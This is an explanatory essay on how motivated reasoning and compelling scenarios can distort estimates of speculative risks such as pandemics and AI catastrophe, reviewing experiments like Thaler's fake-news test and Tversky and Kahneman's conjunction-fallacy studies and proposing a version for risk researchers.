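# Detecting motivated reasoning and the pull of compelling stories in research on speculative risks

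## What motivated reasoning is, and why speculative risks invite it

A speculative risk is a possible harm with no close precedent, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every year, but they have no such record for a pathogen that kills everyone or an AI system that escapes human control. The gravest speculative risks are existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters study them, and some governments and donors spend money based on their findings.

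Events rarely show whether research on speculative risks is right. One forecaster may put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% and another at 0.01%, and both may retire before anything happens that shows either was wrong. That leaves room for influences on belief other than evidence. People may reach the conclusions they want to reach. They may also judge an account of the future plausible because it is gripping. Either influence could lead them to overestimate or underestimate a risk.

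### Wanting to be right, and wanting a particular answer

The standard account of how wishes affect belief comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed some three decades of experiments. She counted as a motive "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and she distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025) that a person can have both at once. Researchers now usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates, so that someone handles evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want to reach.

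Accuracy goals mostly improve people's reasoning. In experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But more effort doesn't correct a bad method. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgments were more likely to weaken a sensible prediction after reading irrelevant details, apparently because they thought harder about those details.

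On Kunda's account, people with directional goals try to justify the conclusion they want with a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules of inference that would support it. The search is biased, but it feels like honest inquiry because every item they retrieve may be genuine. If they cannot build the case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. In a study of extraverts and introverts, Kunda and two colleagues showed this limit on what people can believe. Extraverts who had just learned that introversion was good for them rated themselves less extraverted than other extraverts rated themselves, but still much more extraverted than introverts did.

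If Kunda is right about this limit on wishful belief, wishes should have most influence where people know least, as with speculative risks. An extravert who would rather be an introvert has years of sociable behaviour to explain away. Someone who would like to believe that a new technology will (or won't) end civilisation faces no comparable body of facts, and can make a respectable case for a very wide range of probabilities. Applying Kunda's account to these risks is an extrapolation, since the experiments in her review concern personality, health and policy, not human extinction.

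### Other ways to arrive at the same error

Suppose a biologist announces a 20% chance that an engineered pathogen will end civilisation this century, and the figure is much too high. She might be lying, knowing that the evidence is weaker than she claims, or she might have convinced herself of the figure through motivated reasoning.

Or she might dread the conclusion but already believe it, and so accept studies that agree with her without much scrutiny while looking for flaws in those that don't. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true.

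She may also have made no error of reasoning that anyone could find. Suppose a hundred biologists looked into the question, their honest estimates varied widely, and only the few with high estimates went on to study it full time. A survey of specialists would then give a high estimate. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion caused by which people, claims or cases come to be observed. Finally, she may have read a vivid account of an outbreak and been swayed by the story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this good-story bias, the tendency to overrate scenarios because they make good stories. It can affect people who have no stake in the outcome.

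In practice, it is hard to distinguish the effects of wanting something to be true from those of expecting it to be. Kunda thought that a wish might only prompt a question ("is the thing I hope for true?"), which people would then investigate by looking for confirming instances, as they ordinarily do. A belief that someone merely expects to be true could gain support in the same way. She also cites an experiment in which people examined an implausible claim, that caffeine might be good for them, about as critically as others examined a threatening one. Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to identify motivated reasoning among the field's open questions.

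### Choosing, judging and remembering evidence

Of the three points at which a motive can affect reasoning, psychologists have studied the choice of evidence most systematically. In a typical experiment, a participant states an opinion or makes a decision, then picks what to read from a list of article titles, half of them on her side and half against. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 300 results from such studies and found an average preference for material on the participant's own side of 0.36 standard deviations. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.92, or almost two choices of supporting material for every choice of opposing material. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people will seek out the other side about one time in three.

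The preference varied widely around this average. It was 0.51 on issues that bear on people's lasting values, such as abortion or euthanasia, compared with 0.24 on other issues. People with little confidence in their own view avoided the other side more than confident people did. The preference reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for the participant's task, for instance because they were about to debate the subject, though only 11 of the 300 results come from that condition. In 84% of the samples, the participants were university students. The samples that included other people showed a stronger bias. Hart and colleagues found no sign that journals had inflated the average by publishing only positive results.

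Human survival is very closely tied to people's values, which points towards the higher figure. Researchers who must answer critics in print have a practical reason to read the critics' papers, which points the other way. But someone who reads opponents only to rebut them can learn very little, even from extensive reading.

Wishes also affect how people judge evidence once they have it. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among the men, heavy and light coffee drinkers did not differ. Men presumably start out with much the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so the sceptical women differed from the other readers in having something to lose if the article was right. In a follow-up with Sherman, readers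 with something to lose listed fewer strengths in a study's method. They agreed with the other readers about which parts of the method were better, but rated every part lower.

The evidence that motivation biases memory is more equivocal. People whom experimenters persuaded that toothbrushing was bad for them recalled brushing less often than people who heard the opposite. They may have searched their memories selectively, but they may equally have changed their view of toothbrushing and inferred from it how often they had brushed. Kunda's work on personality found more clearly that people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it sooner. Even so, Kunda conceded that the case for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad".

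### What honest updating would look like

To call a judgment biased one needs some idea of the unbiased one. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which means changing a probability in response to evidence as the rules of probability require. It takes two inputs. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With the prior written as odds, the rule is a multiplication:

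$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Say Ana gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that some new technology will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Then a laboratory reports an accident of a kind that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Reassuring news that is three times as probable if the claim is false would then bring her back to 10%.

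Suppose ten independent pieces of news arrive, five with a likelihood ratio of 3 and five with a ratio of 1/3. Ana weighs them all correctly and ends where she began, at 10%. Ben also starts at 10%, but he has built a career on the danger. He accepts the five alarming items at full strength but finds a small fault in each reassuring one, so he counts it at 1/2 instead of 1/3. He ends at about 46%. Clara, who would much prefer the danger to be imaginary, accepts the reassuring items at full strength but counts each alarming one at 2 instead of 3. She ends at about 1.4%. The numbers are invented, but a modest bias in grading evidence multiplies whenever it goes the same way every time, even among people who, like Ben and Clara, read everything and tell no lies.

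An actuary could count cases of house fires and show Ben that his likelihood ratio of 1/2 was wrong, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no cases to count, so the ratio is a matter of judgment. Judging a study harshly doesn't prove a motive either, because someone with good grounds for a belief is right to be suspicious of a single study that contradicts it. From the outside, this can look exactly like motivated reasoning, so separating the two takes a specially designed experiment.

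### Why experience does not settle the matter

Asking people with long experience may help avoid these problems, but only under some conditions. Daniel Kahneman, best known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied professionals whose quick judgments serve them well, worked together to identify those conditions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on whether the environment is predictable enough to contain regularities and whether the person has had an opportunity to learn them.

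A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" meets both conditions, because weather has patterns and she finds out the next day whether it rained, thousands of times over. A forecaster of human extinction has no resolved cases to learn from. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast. If it doesn't happen by 2100, that gives only one data point, after the forecaster has died. There may also be no stable patterns to learn, since the technologies in question may behave unlike anything before them.

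Because speculative risks provide little feedback, a specialist's years in the field add little authority to her intuition that a catastrophe is likely or absurd. A veteran engineer who feels strongly that her system is safe learned that feeling from ordinary faults, and has had no practice at recognising an extraordinary one. The lack of feedback is less of a problem for explicit arguments, whose steps other people can inspect, and for judgments about the parts of a problem where feedback does exist, such as how often laboratories leak.

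### Motives to warn and motives to dismiss

People who warn of a speculative risk may have several reasons to want it to be real. The threat gives them status and a private sense of importance, because their work seems to help save humanity. Their institutes would lose funding if the danger turned out to be negligible. Their friends and colleagues often share the belief, so doubt looks disloyal. And those who have warned of the danger for years while most people ignored them would be vindicated if it proved real.

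Motives for dismissing a risk are just as easy to list. Companies profit from the technology. Engineers and scientists have careers in it and would not enjoy learning that their work was dangerous. Dismissal is comfortable, because most people would rather not think about the death of everyone they love. People also tend to think they are less at risk than their peers, and Andrew Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* (existential risk) describes this optimism in AI developers. The paper adds some errors that can occur without a motive, such as overrating one's control over events and growing fond of whatever one sees every day.

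Critch wrote his list in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, then cut it at the request of a prospective co-author. He recalls that academics at the time were reluctant to acknowledge the risk for fear of looking weird. Concern for one's career therefore favours whatever view one's colleagues find respectable, whether that view overstates or understates the risk. Critch acknowledged in the draft that the list is one-sided. He left out overestimation of risk because it did not seem to be holding back AI development. That may be a fair reason for choosing what to work on, but it doesn't show that overestimation is rare.

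Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, are more even-handed. They note that nobody can remember an extinction, which may lead people to underrate the chance of one. Repetition can mislead in either direction, whether people keep reading headlines about doom or keep hearing companies say their products are safe. These are predictions from general psychology, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether they hold for AI. Nobody can yet use this literature to rank the motives on either side by strength. If Hutmacher and colleagues are right that motivated reasoning grows as a belief becomes more central to a person's identity, it should be strongest in people who have spent their careers on the question, who are also the people everyone else consults.

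### A suspect origin does not make a belief false

Someone's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a man who sells smoke alarms has every reason to tell you that your wiring is dangerous, but he may be right.

Discovering that someone has a motive to make a claim can remove a reason to believe it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose Ana starts at 10% again and hears an expert warn of the danger. She thinks he is three times as likely to give this warning if the danger is real, so she moves to 25%. Then she learns that his salary depends on the danger, and decides that he would have given the warning either way. The likelihood ratio of his warning is now 1, so she should return to 10%, not drop to 2%. Likewise, discounting a company's assurance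 that nothing can go wrong gives her no evidence of danger.

If the expert gave reasons for his verdict, Ana can evaluate them regardless of his salary. His motive is only indirectly relevant to them. Someone with strong incentives and plenty of time will usually have found the best arguments for his side, so if his arguments are weak, that is some evidence that no better ones exist.

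## An experiment that separates motivated reasoning from honest updating

In the example above, Ben ended at 46% because he had built a career on the danger and graded reassuring news too harshly. Suppose Dora has no stake, reads the same ten items, and also ends at 46%. She counts the reassuring items at 1/2 each instead of 1/3 because the laboratory that published them has exaggerated its safety record before. An observer who knew only what Ben and Dora read and concluded could not tell whose reasoning was motivated.

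Honest readers can even update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose a company announces that its new system has passed a safety test. One reader trusts the company and becomes less worried. Another becomes more worried because she thinks the company publicises such tests only when its own engineers have warned about a system. Both have updated correctly, given what they believe about the company.

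### Why beliefs alone do not reveal a motive

Political scientists call this the observational equivalence problem. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) applies it to the divide between Democrats and Republicans over climate change, which many researchers had attributed to Republicans rejecting unwelcome science. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence fits equally well with people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

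Honest updating can also explain the main kinds of evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. In one study, people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have wanted to hear their own view again, or they may have been avoiding outlets they thought unreliable. In an experiment, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. That looks like motivated reasoning, but knowledgeable Republicans may simply have had little faith in climate scientists. Another experiment tested eight messages urging government action on the climate, and three of them made Republicans less supportive. This could also be honest updating, because a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to hers has reason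 to do the opposite of what he advises.

Druckman and McGrath claim only that researchers have seldom identified motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier work does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable. Distinguishing motivated reasoning from honest updating matters in practice because someone who distrusts a source may listen to a better one, whereas someone protecting a conclusion will find fault with that one too. Honest updating can also lead people to false beliefs. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath cite, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory moved both liberals and conservatives towards believing the theory.

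The political scientist Andrew Little gives the problem a mathematical form. In his model, a person wants accurate beliefs but also finds some beliefs pleasant. Let $q_i$ be the probability that her evidence supports for possibility $i$, and $v_i$ how much she likes believing in it. She pays a penalty for moving away from $q$, which Little measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives the belief that best balances the two aims:

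$$\tilde p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{v_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{v_j}}$$

Little points out that this has the same form as Bayesian updating, with $e^{v_i}$ in place of the likelihood of some evidence, so the wish acts like one more piece of evidence. Suppose new evidence $s$ arrives, with probability $f(s \mid i)$ if possibility $i$ is true. The motivated person's belief is then proportional to $q_i \times f(s \mid i) \times e^{v_i}$. An honest person whose prior was proportional to $q_i\, e^{v_i}$ would reach the same belief.

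Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and one person's wish to be vindicated multiplies their odds by 3. That person puts the chance at 25%, and so does an honest person with a more pessimistic prior. When both hear of an accident with a likelihood ratio of 3, both move to 50%, and they will keep agreeing however much evidence arrives.

This equivalence assumes that both people agree on how probable the evidence is under each possibility, that the strength of the wish stays fixed as evidence comes in, and that the observer has no independent way of knowing what the honest prior would have been. The last assumption nearly always holds for speculative risks, which lack past frequencies. Ben breaks the second, since his wish affects every reassuring item he reads, but Dora shows that an honest person with different views of the source can also match him.

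### How Thaler's test works

An experimenter can avoid the problem by using a message that every honest person should respond to in the same way, whatever their prior. In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler (2022) found a way to construct such a message.

One of his questions gave subjects the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States in 2008, before Barack Obama became president (54 per million people), and asked for the rate in 2016. Each subject gave her median guess, the number she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then randomly picked one of two sources, "True News", which is always correct, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. Without learning which source it had picked, the subject saw a message from that source that the answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. She then rated the chance that the message came from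 True News on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10.

Suppose Erin guesses 60 and the message reads "greater than 60". If True News sent it, the answer is above 60. If Fake News sent it, the answer is below 60. Erin has already said that she finds these equally probable, so

$$\frac{P(\text{"greater"} \mid \text{True News})}{P(\text{"greater"} \mid \text{Fake News})} = \frac{P(\text{answer} > 60)}{P(\text{answer} < 60)} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1$$

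A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves Erin's odds unchanged. The same calculation for "less than 60" also gives 1, so if she began by thinking the two sources equally likely, she should answer 5/10 after either message.

Her opinion about crime no longer affects the calculation. Someone convinced that murder soared under Obama can guess 90, and he will then get a message about 90, which is just as uninformative to him. A subject who suspects that most messages are fake may answer 3/10, but she should give that answer to "greater" and "less" messages alike, so general distrust doesn't create a difference between them. The same goes for people who are slow to change their minds or cling to first impressions, because neither habit favors "greater" over "less".

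Now suppose Erin is a Republican who would like to believe that crime rose under a Democratic president. In Thaler's model, the wish adds a term to her log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{True News} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{Fake News} \mid \text{message})} = \log\frac{P(\text{True News})}{P(\text{Fake News})} + \varphi\,(m_T - m_F)$$

Here $m_T$ and $m_F$ are how attractive it would be for Erin if the message were true or false, and $\varphi$ is how much that attraction affects her beliefs. An honest updater has a $\varphi$ of zero. If Erin's wish has the force of a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her odds on True News are 1.2 to 1 (54.5%) after "greater than 60" and 1 to 1.2 (45.5%) after "less than 60". Neither her prior nor her general level of trust can produce that gap of 9 percentage points, so it must come from her wish.

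Earlier experiments used messages that carried some information and tested whether people learned more from good news than from bad. Of eight that Thaler cites, three found this pattern and five did not. People in such experiments usually respond too little to any information, which can hide a small bias. In Thaler's design the messages carry no information, so an honest person should not respond at all, and underreaction cannot hide the bias.

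### What Thaler found

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. More accurate guesses and judgments gave subjects a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed his attention and comprehension checks, and of those, 897 preferred one party to the other. Subjects answered nine politicised questions on topics such as gun laws, refugees and crime, climate change, and racial discrimination in hiring. Thaler also asked how they thought they had scored compared with other people, and included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

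On average, subjects thought a message that favoured their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that went against it (standard error 0.6 points), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Subjects trusted favourable messages about 4 points more than messages on neutral questions, and unfavourable ones about 5 points less. They also preferred to believe that they had outperformed others.

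More surprisingly, subjects trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics. Someone who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to guess too high. True News then reports that the answer is lower, while Fake News reports that it is higher still, which is what he would like to hear. Subjects did not favour Fake News on neutral questions, where they had no preferred answer. Half the subjects could also revise their guesses after the message. They followed it more readily when it favoured their party and when it pushed them further from the average guess, so messages that contained no information made their beliefs more polarised.

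Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with 1,050 new people. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording but only 3.5 points on new or reworded political questions. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a clear effect. The replication supports the general finding, but the gap on an untested topic will probably be smaller than 9 points.

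The bias is small for any one message. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 is much weaker than the ratio of 3 for the laboratory accident in the earlier example. But if the same bias applied in the same direction to each of ten pieces of news, it would raise someone's estimate from 10% to about 41%. Thaler did not test such a sequence. He notes that good information limits the distortion, and that motivated reasoners would become less polarised if they received precise evidence, but researchers on speculative risks rarely receive such evidence.

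Some of the beliefs that subjects were motivated to hold offered no comfort, such as the Republican belief that refugees commit more crime and the Democratic belief that employers discriminate severely. Thaler concludes that people favoured beliefs that supported their political identity, whether or not those beliefs were cheerful. So a risk researcher who would hate to see a catastrophe could still have a motive for believing in one.

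### Could something else explain the gap?

The derivation assumes that people report their medians. Some might report their mean instead, and the two differ when a belief is lopsided. Thaler therefore separately analyzed the guesses that lay exactly halfway between the subject's upper and lower bounds, about a third of the total, and found a similar gap.

After their first guess, subjects on average moved further in the direction that favored their side. Merely cheering for their side would not explain this, because a subject who wanted to make a political statement could already have done so in her first guess and would have no reason to move further.

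One alternative explanation is harder to exclude. People may have made hasty first guesses that leaned against their own party, then thought again when the message appeared and honestly reached a more partisan view. In that case, their first guesses were not their true medians. Thaler's best evidence against this is that subjects spent about the same time on pleasing messages (14.6 seconds) as on displeasing ones (14.8 seconds), though they could still have thought harder about one kind than the other.

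The test also depends on the experimenter guessing correctly what people want to believe. If Thaler had been wrong about which answer pleased Republicans, he might have found no gap among highly motivated people. And he cannot tell a person with a strong wish who tends to resist wishes from a person with a weak wish who tends to give in to them, because answers depend only on the strength of the wish multiplied by the person's tendency to give in.

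### Other ways to isolate a motive

Researchers have also tested for motivated reasoning using a puzzle with a logically correct answer. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Solving it requires looking for cards that could break the rule, and most people fail to do so. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), gave some participants a rule that implied their own early death, or the truth of a stereotype that threatened them. These participants did far better than people who tested a harmless or agreeable rule. The correct cards don't depend on what anyone believes about the rule, so a different prior cannot justify a wrong choice. Priors might still explain the difference in performance, since people may search harder for counterexamples to a rule they find implausible,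 even if it doesn't threaten them.

In *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, the psychologist Jared Celniker (2022) asked participants to grade the method of a politically relevant study, such as one on whether capital punishment reduces murder. He first measured what they wanted to be true and what they expected to be true. Half then graded the method before learning the study's result, and half afterwards. Participants who didn't know the result couldn't grade the method by whether they liked that result, so their grades served as an impartial baseline.

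Across four experiments with 4,010 participants, prior beliefs influenced the grades more when people knew the result. The bias came much more from marking down unwelcome studies than from praising welcome ones. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports that participants' preferences and expectations each biased the grades independently.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost had objected to earlier research of this kind that a surprising result can be an honest reason to doubt a method. Celniker replies that people who downgrade every study that contradicts them can never discover that they are wrong. He also asked about specific features of a study, such as its sample size, which is no less adequate when the result is unwelcome. This second reply is less convincing for broad judgments of quality than for sample size. The separate effect of preferences is better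 evidence of a motive, but if the questions captured only part of what people expected, some of that expectation could show up in the statistics as preference.

Assigning the motive at random avoids this difficulty. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) recruited 1,411 Americans across two experiments and gave them identities unrelated to their politics. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether claims were true, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

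Hubeny and his colleagues assigned people to teams at random, so members of Team Spain had no more reason than anyone else to think well of Spain. The researchers measured how well people told true statements from false ones and, separately, how readily they accepted statements, whether true or false. People more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team, even though the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

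This is the cleanest evidence that a motive can cause bias on its own. But an attachment to Team Spain is only a few minutes old, and real opponents also differ in what they have read and whom they trust, so we can't infer much from its effect about how much of a real disagreement comes from motives. Thaler's design is more useful for studying a profession because it can test people with the commitments they already have.

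### A version for people who study risk

None of these experiments tested people who research speculative risks. Thaler's subjects came from Mechanical Turk, and Hubeny's from Prolific, a similar marketplace. Thaler suggests other researchers can use his design with any factual question with a numerical answer, but several things would have to change.

An experimenter has to know the answer to a question to send a true or false message about it, so she cannot ask about the probability of human extinction. She could instead ask about facts that bear on the risk, such as how many accidental infections a laboratory register recorded last year, or what share of AI researchers in a survey gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Thaler similarly asked what percentage of scientists attributed climate change mostly to human activity. The facts would have to be obscure enough that specialists did not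 already know them. A bias about these facts would suggest, but not prove, a bias about extinction.

Confusing the mean with the median would matter more. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 90% chance that the register lists about 10 accidents and a 10% chance that it lists about 1,000. Her median is about 10, but her mean is 109. If she gives 109 as her guess, she is 90% sure that the true number is lower, so she will honestly rate the message "less than 109" as 90% likely to be true. An experimenter who took 109 for her median would conclude that she wanted to play accidents down. Beliefs about rare disasters are often lopsided like this, so participants would need practice questions, or a format that made them choose between two equally likely ranges.

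It would also be harder to know which answers people want to be true. Thaler could ask people how warmly they felt towards each party, but a risk researcher may dread a catastrophe and still gain standing from warning of one. The experimenter would have to state in advance which answers should please which people, for example by comparing employees of companies that build a technology with staff of groups that campaign against it. If she got this wrong, opposite biases could cancel out. Comparing Fake News with True News partly avoids this problem, because she can infer which way a person's wishes lean from the direction of their mistakes. She would still need neutral questions to check that specialists don't favour Fake News when they have nothing at stake.

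The experiment may still work with the small number of specialists. Thaler's study of 897 partisans had a standard error of 0.6 points. If 100 researchers answered as many questions and their answers varied as much, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. A gap of 9 points would be easy to detect, but a gap of 3.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The test is worth running on experts too. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment on politicised topics, including climate change and public health. People with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false overall, but on some topics higher ability made motivated judgments worse. More complex topics also drew more motivated reasoning. If that pattern extends to speculative risks, which are very complex, clever specialists could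 be more prone to the bias than Thaler's subjects.

Specialists might see through the experiment, however. Many forecasters know Bayes' rule well enough to notice that the message is uninformative, and would answer 5/10 every time. They would pass without showing how they treat an ambiguous paper in their ordinary work. Celniker's blinding would be harder to see through, since each person grades a study only once. An experimenter could give researchers the method of a study on laboratory leaks to grade, tell half of them the result beforehand, and randomly vary whether that result is alarming or reassuring. She would first have to ask them both what they expected the study to find and what they hoped it would find, to separate surprise from disappointment.

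## Why a detailed scenario can seem more likely than a bare one

The experiments described so far test for the influence of wishes. But a reader with no such wish can still overrate a risk if she judges its probability by how convincing an account of it sounds. Psychologists can detect this error without knowing the true probabilities, because some combinations of estimates violate the rules of probability. Researchers on speculative risks can therefore look for it without waiting to see whether the predicted events happen.

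### The forecasters in Istanbul

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 attendees estimated the chances of several events for the following year. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report that one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension of relations would occur. An invasion was easy to imagine, since Poland's government had imposed martial law in December 1981.

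Each forecaster chose from nine probability categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The two averages cannot both be right. Let $A$ be the suspension and $B$ the invasion. Then

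$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of an invasion given that a suspension happens. It is never more than 1, so the product is never more than $P(A)$. Put another way, every possible 1983 that contains both events also contains a suspension. The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

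The second average is 3.4 times the first, and this ratio understates the inconsistency, because relations could also have been suspended without an invasion. If half of all possible suspensions would have followed an invasion of Poland, then 0.47% for both events implies 0.94% for a suspension, nearly seven times the first group's average.

The forecasters made the same error about oil. They put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but the probability of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 students in British Columbia, the average estimated probability was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. These scenarios are one sentence long, so the effect doesn't require a reader to become emotionally absorbed in a story.

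In Istanbul, separate groups of forecasters judged the two statements, so nobody who judged the shorter one had seen the longer one. A forecaster who saw both might have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that using separate groups rules out this innocent explanation.

Separate groups also have a drawback. No individual forecaster contradicted herself, so the experiment shows that at least one group was wrong but not which one. The scenario may have inflated the second group's estimates, or the first group may have failed to think of Poland, a relevant possibility the scenario would have brought to mind.

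### How a cause makes the longer account feel more probable

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who read about a cause and its effect naturally consider how probable the effect would be if the cause occurred. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and that if it did, there would be a 40% chance of relations breaking down. The probability of both is then 0.4%, but she has just been thinking about 40%, which pulls her estimate up. Tversky and Kahneman claim only that people anchor on the effect's probability given the cause when they estimate the probability of both, not that they confuse the two.

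Tversky and Kahneman tested the importance of the causal link with a question about a Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option cannot be more probable, because it includes the first, but 58% chose it. In another version, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same as before, but only 29% of students made the error. Much of the original second option's appeal had come from the connection between age and heart attacks.

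Adding a motive can make a scenario seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although he might have killed for many other reasons.

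In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, adding a motive to a scenario tends to raise estimates of its probability when the motive explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. They suspect the oil scenario had a smaller effect than the Polish one because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption already thinks of high prices. For speculative risks, this means that the most misleading scenarios resemble the most informative ones, because both supply a plausible cause that readers had not considered.

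### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Specifying an invasion of Poland narrows the ways relations might break down. Detail can also make an event seem more likely without narrowing it. People tend to judge "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more probable than "natural causes", even though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support $s$, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person brings to mind. When she compares a description $A$ with an alternative $B$, the probability she gives $A$ is

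$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If $A$ covers two possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, then naming them usually brings more evidence to mind than the general description does:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Suppose Ana considers whether a global catastrophe will happen this century. For her, the bare phrase "a global catastrophe" has support of 2 and "no global catastrophe" has support of 18, so she answers 2/20, or 10%. Later, someone asks her separately about four possible causes of the first such catastrophe: a pandemic, a nuclear war, an AI system, or anything else. Each has support of 1, against 19 for it not happening, so she gives each 1/20, or 5%. Only one catastrophe can be the first, so the four probabilities should add up to the 10% she gave the whole, but they add up to 20%. If a single question had listed all four causes, she would have compared support of 4 with the original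 18 and answered 4/22, or about 18%.

Listing ways people might avoid a catastrophe has the opposite effect. If Ana thinks through treaties, safer laboratories, better warning systems and so on until the support for "no global catastrophe" reaches 36, her estimate falls to 2/38, or about 5%. She has learned nothing new in any of these cases. Someone who wanted to alarm or reassure her could choose which side of the question to describe in detail.

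Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess grows when the evidence fits several possibilities. News that governments have stopped cooperating, for instance, makes a pandemic, a war and an uncontrolled AI system all seem more likely, and someone who considers them one at a time may count the same news three times.

Later research supports the general pattern, but not the claim that listing parts always raises an estimate. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a test of support theory in travel decisions, calls the effect robust and reports that breaking a description into parts also raised people's estimates of carbon emissions. However, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the listed examples were and did not find the predicted effect. In later experiments with two colleagues, they found that unusual examples could lower an estimate. For example, people thought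 death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease was less probable than death from disease. So a writer who illustrates a serious risk with an outlandish example may persuade readers that the whole category is far-fetched.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that detailed scenarios can lead experts to give probabilities that can't all be right. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed accounts of how different futures might come about for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. The exercises raised their estimates for many futures at once, including mutually exclusive ones, until the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

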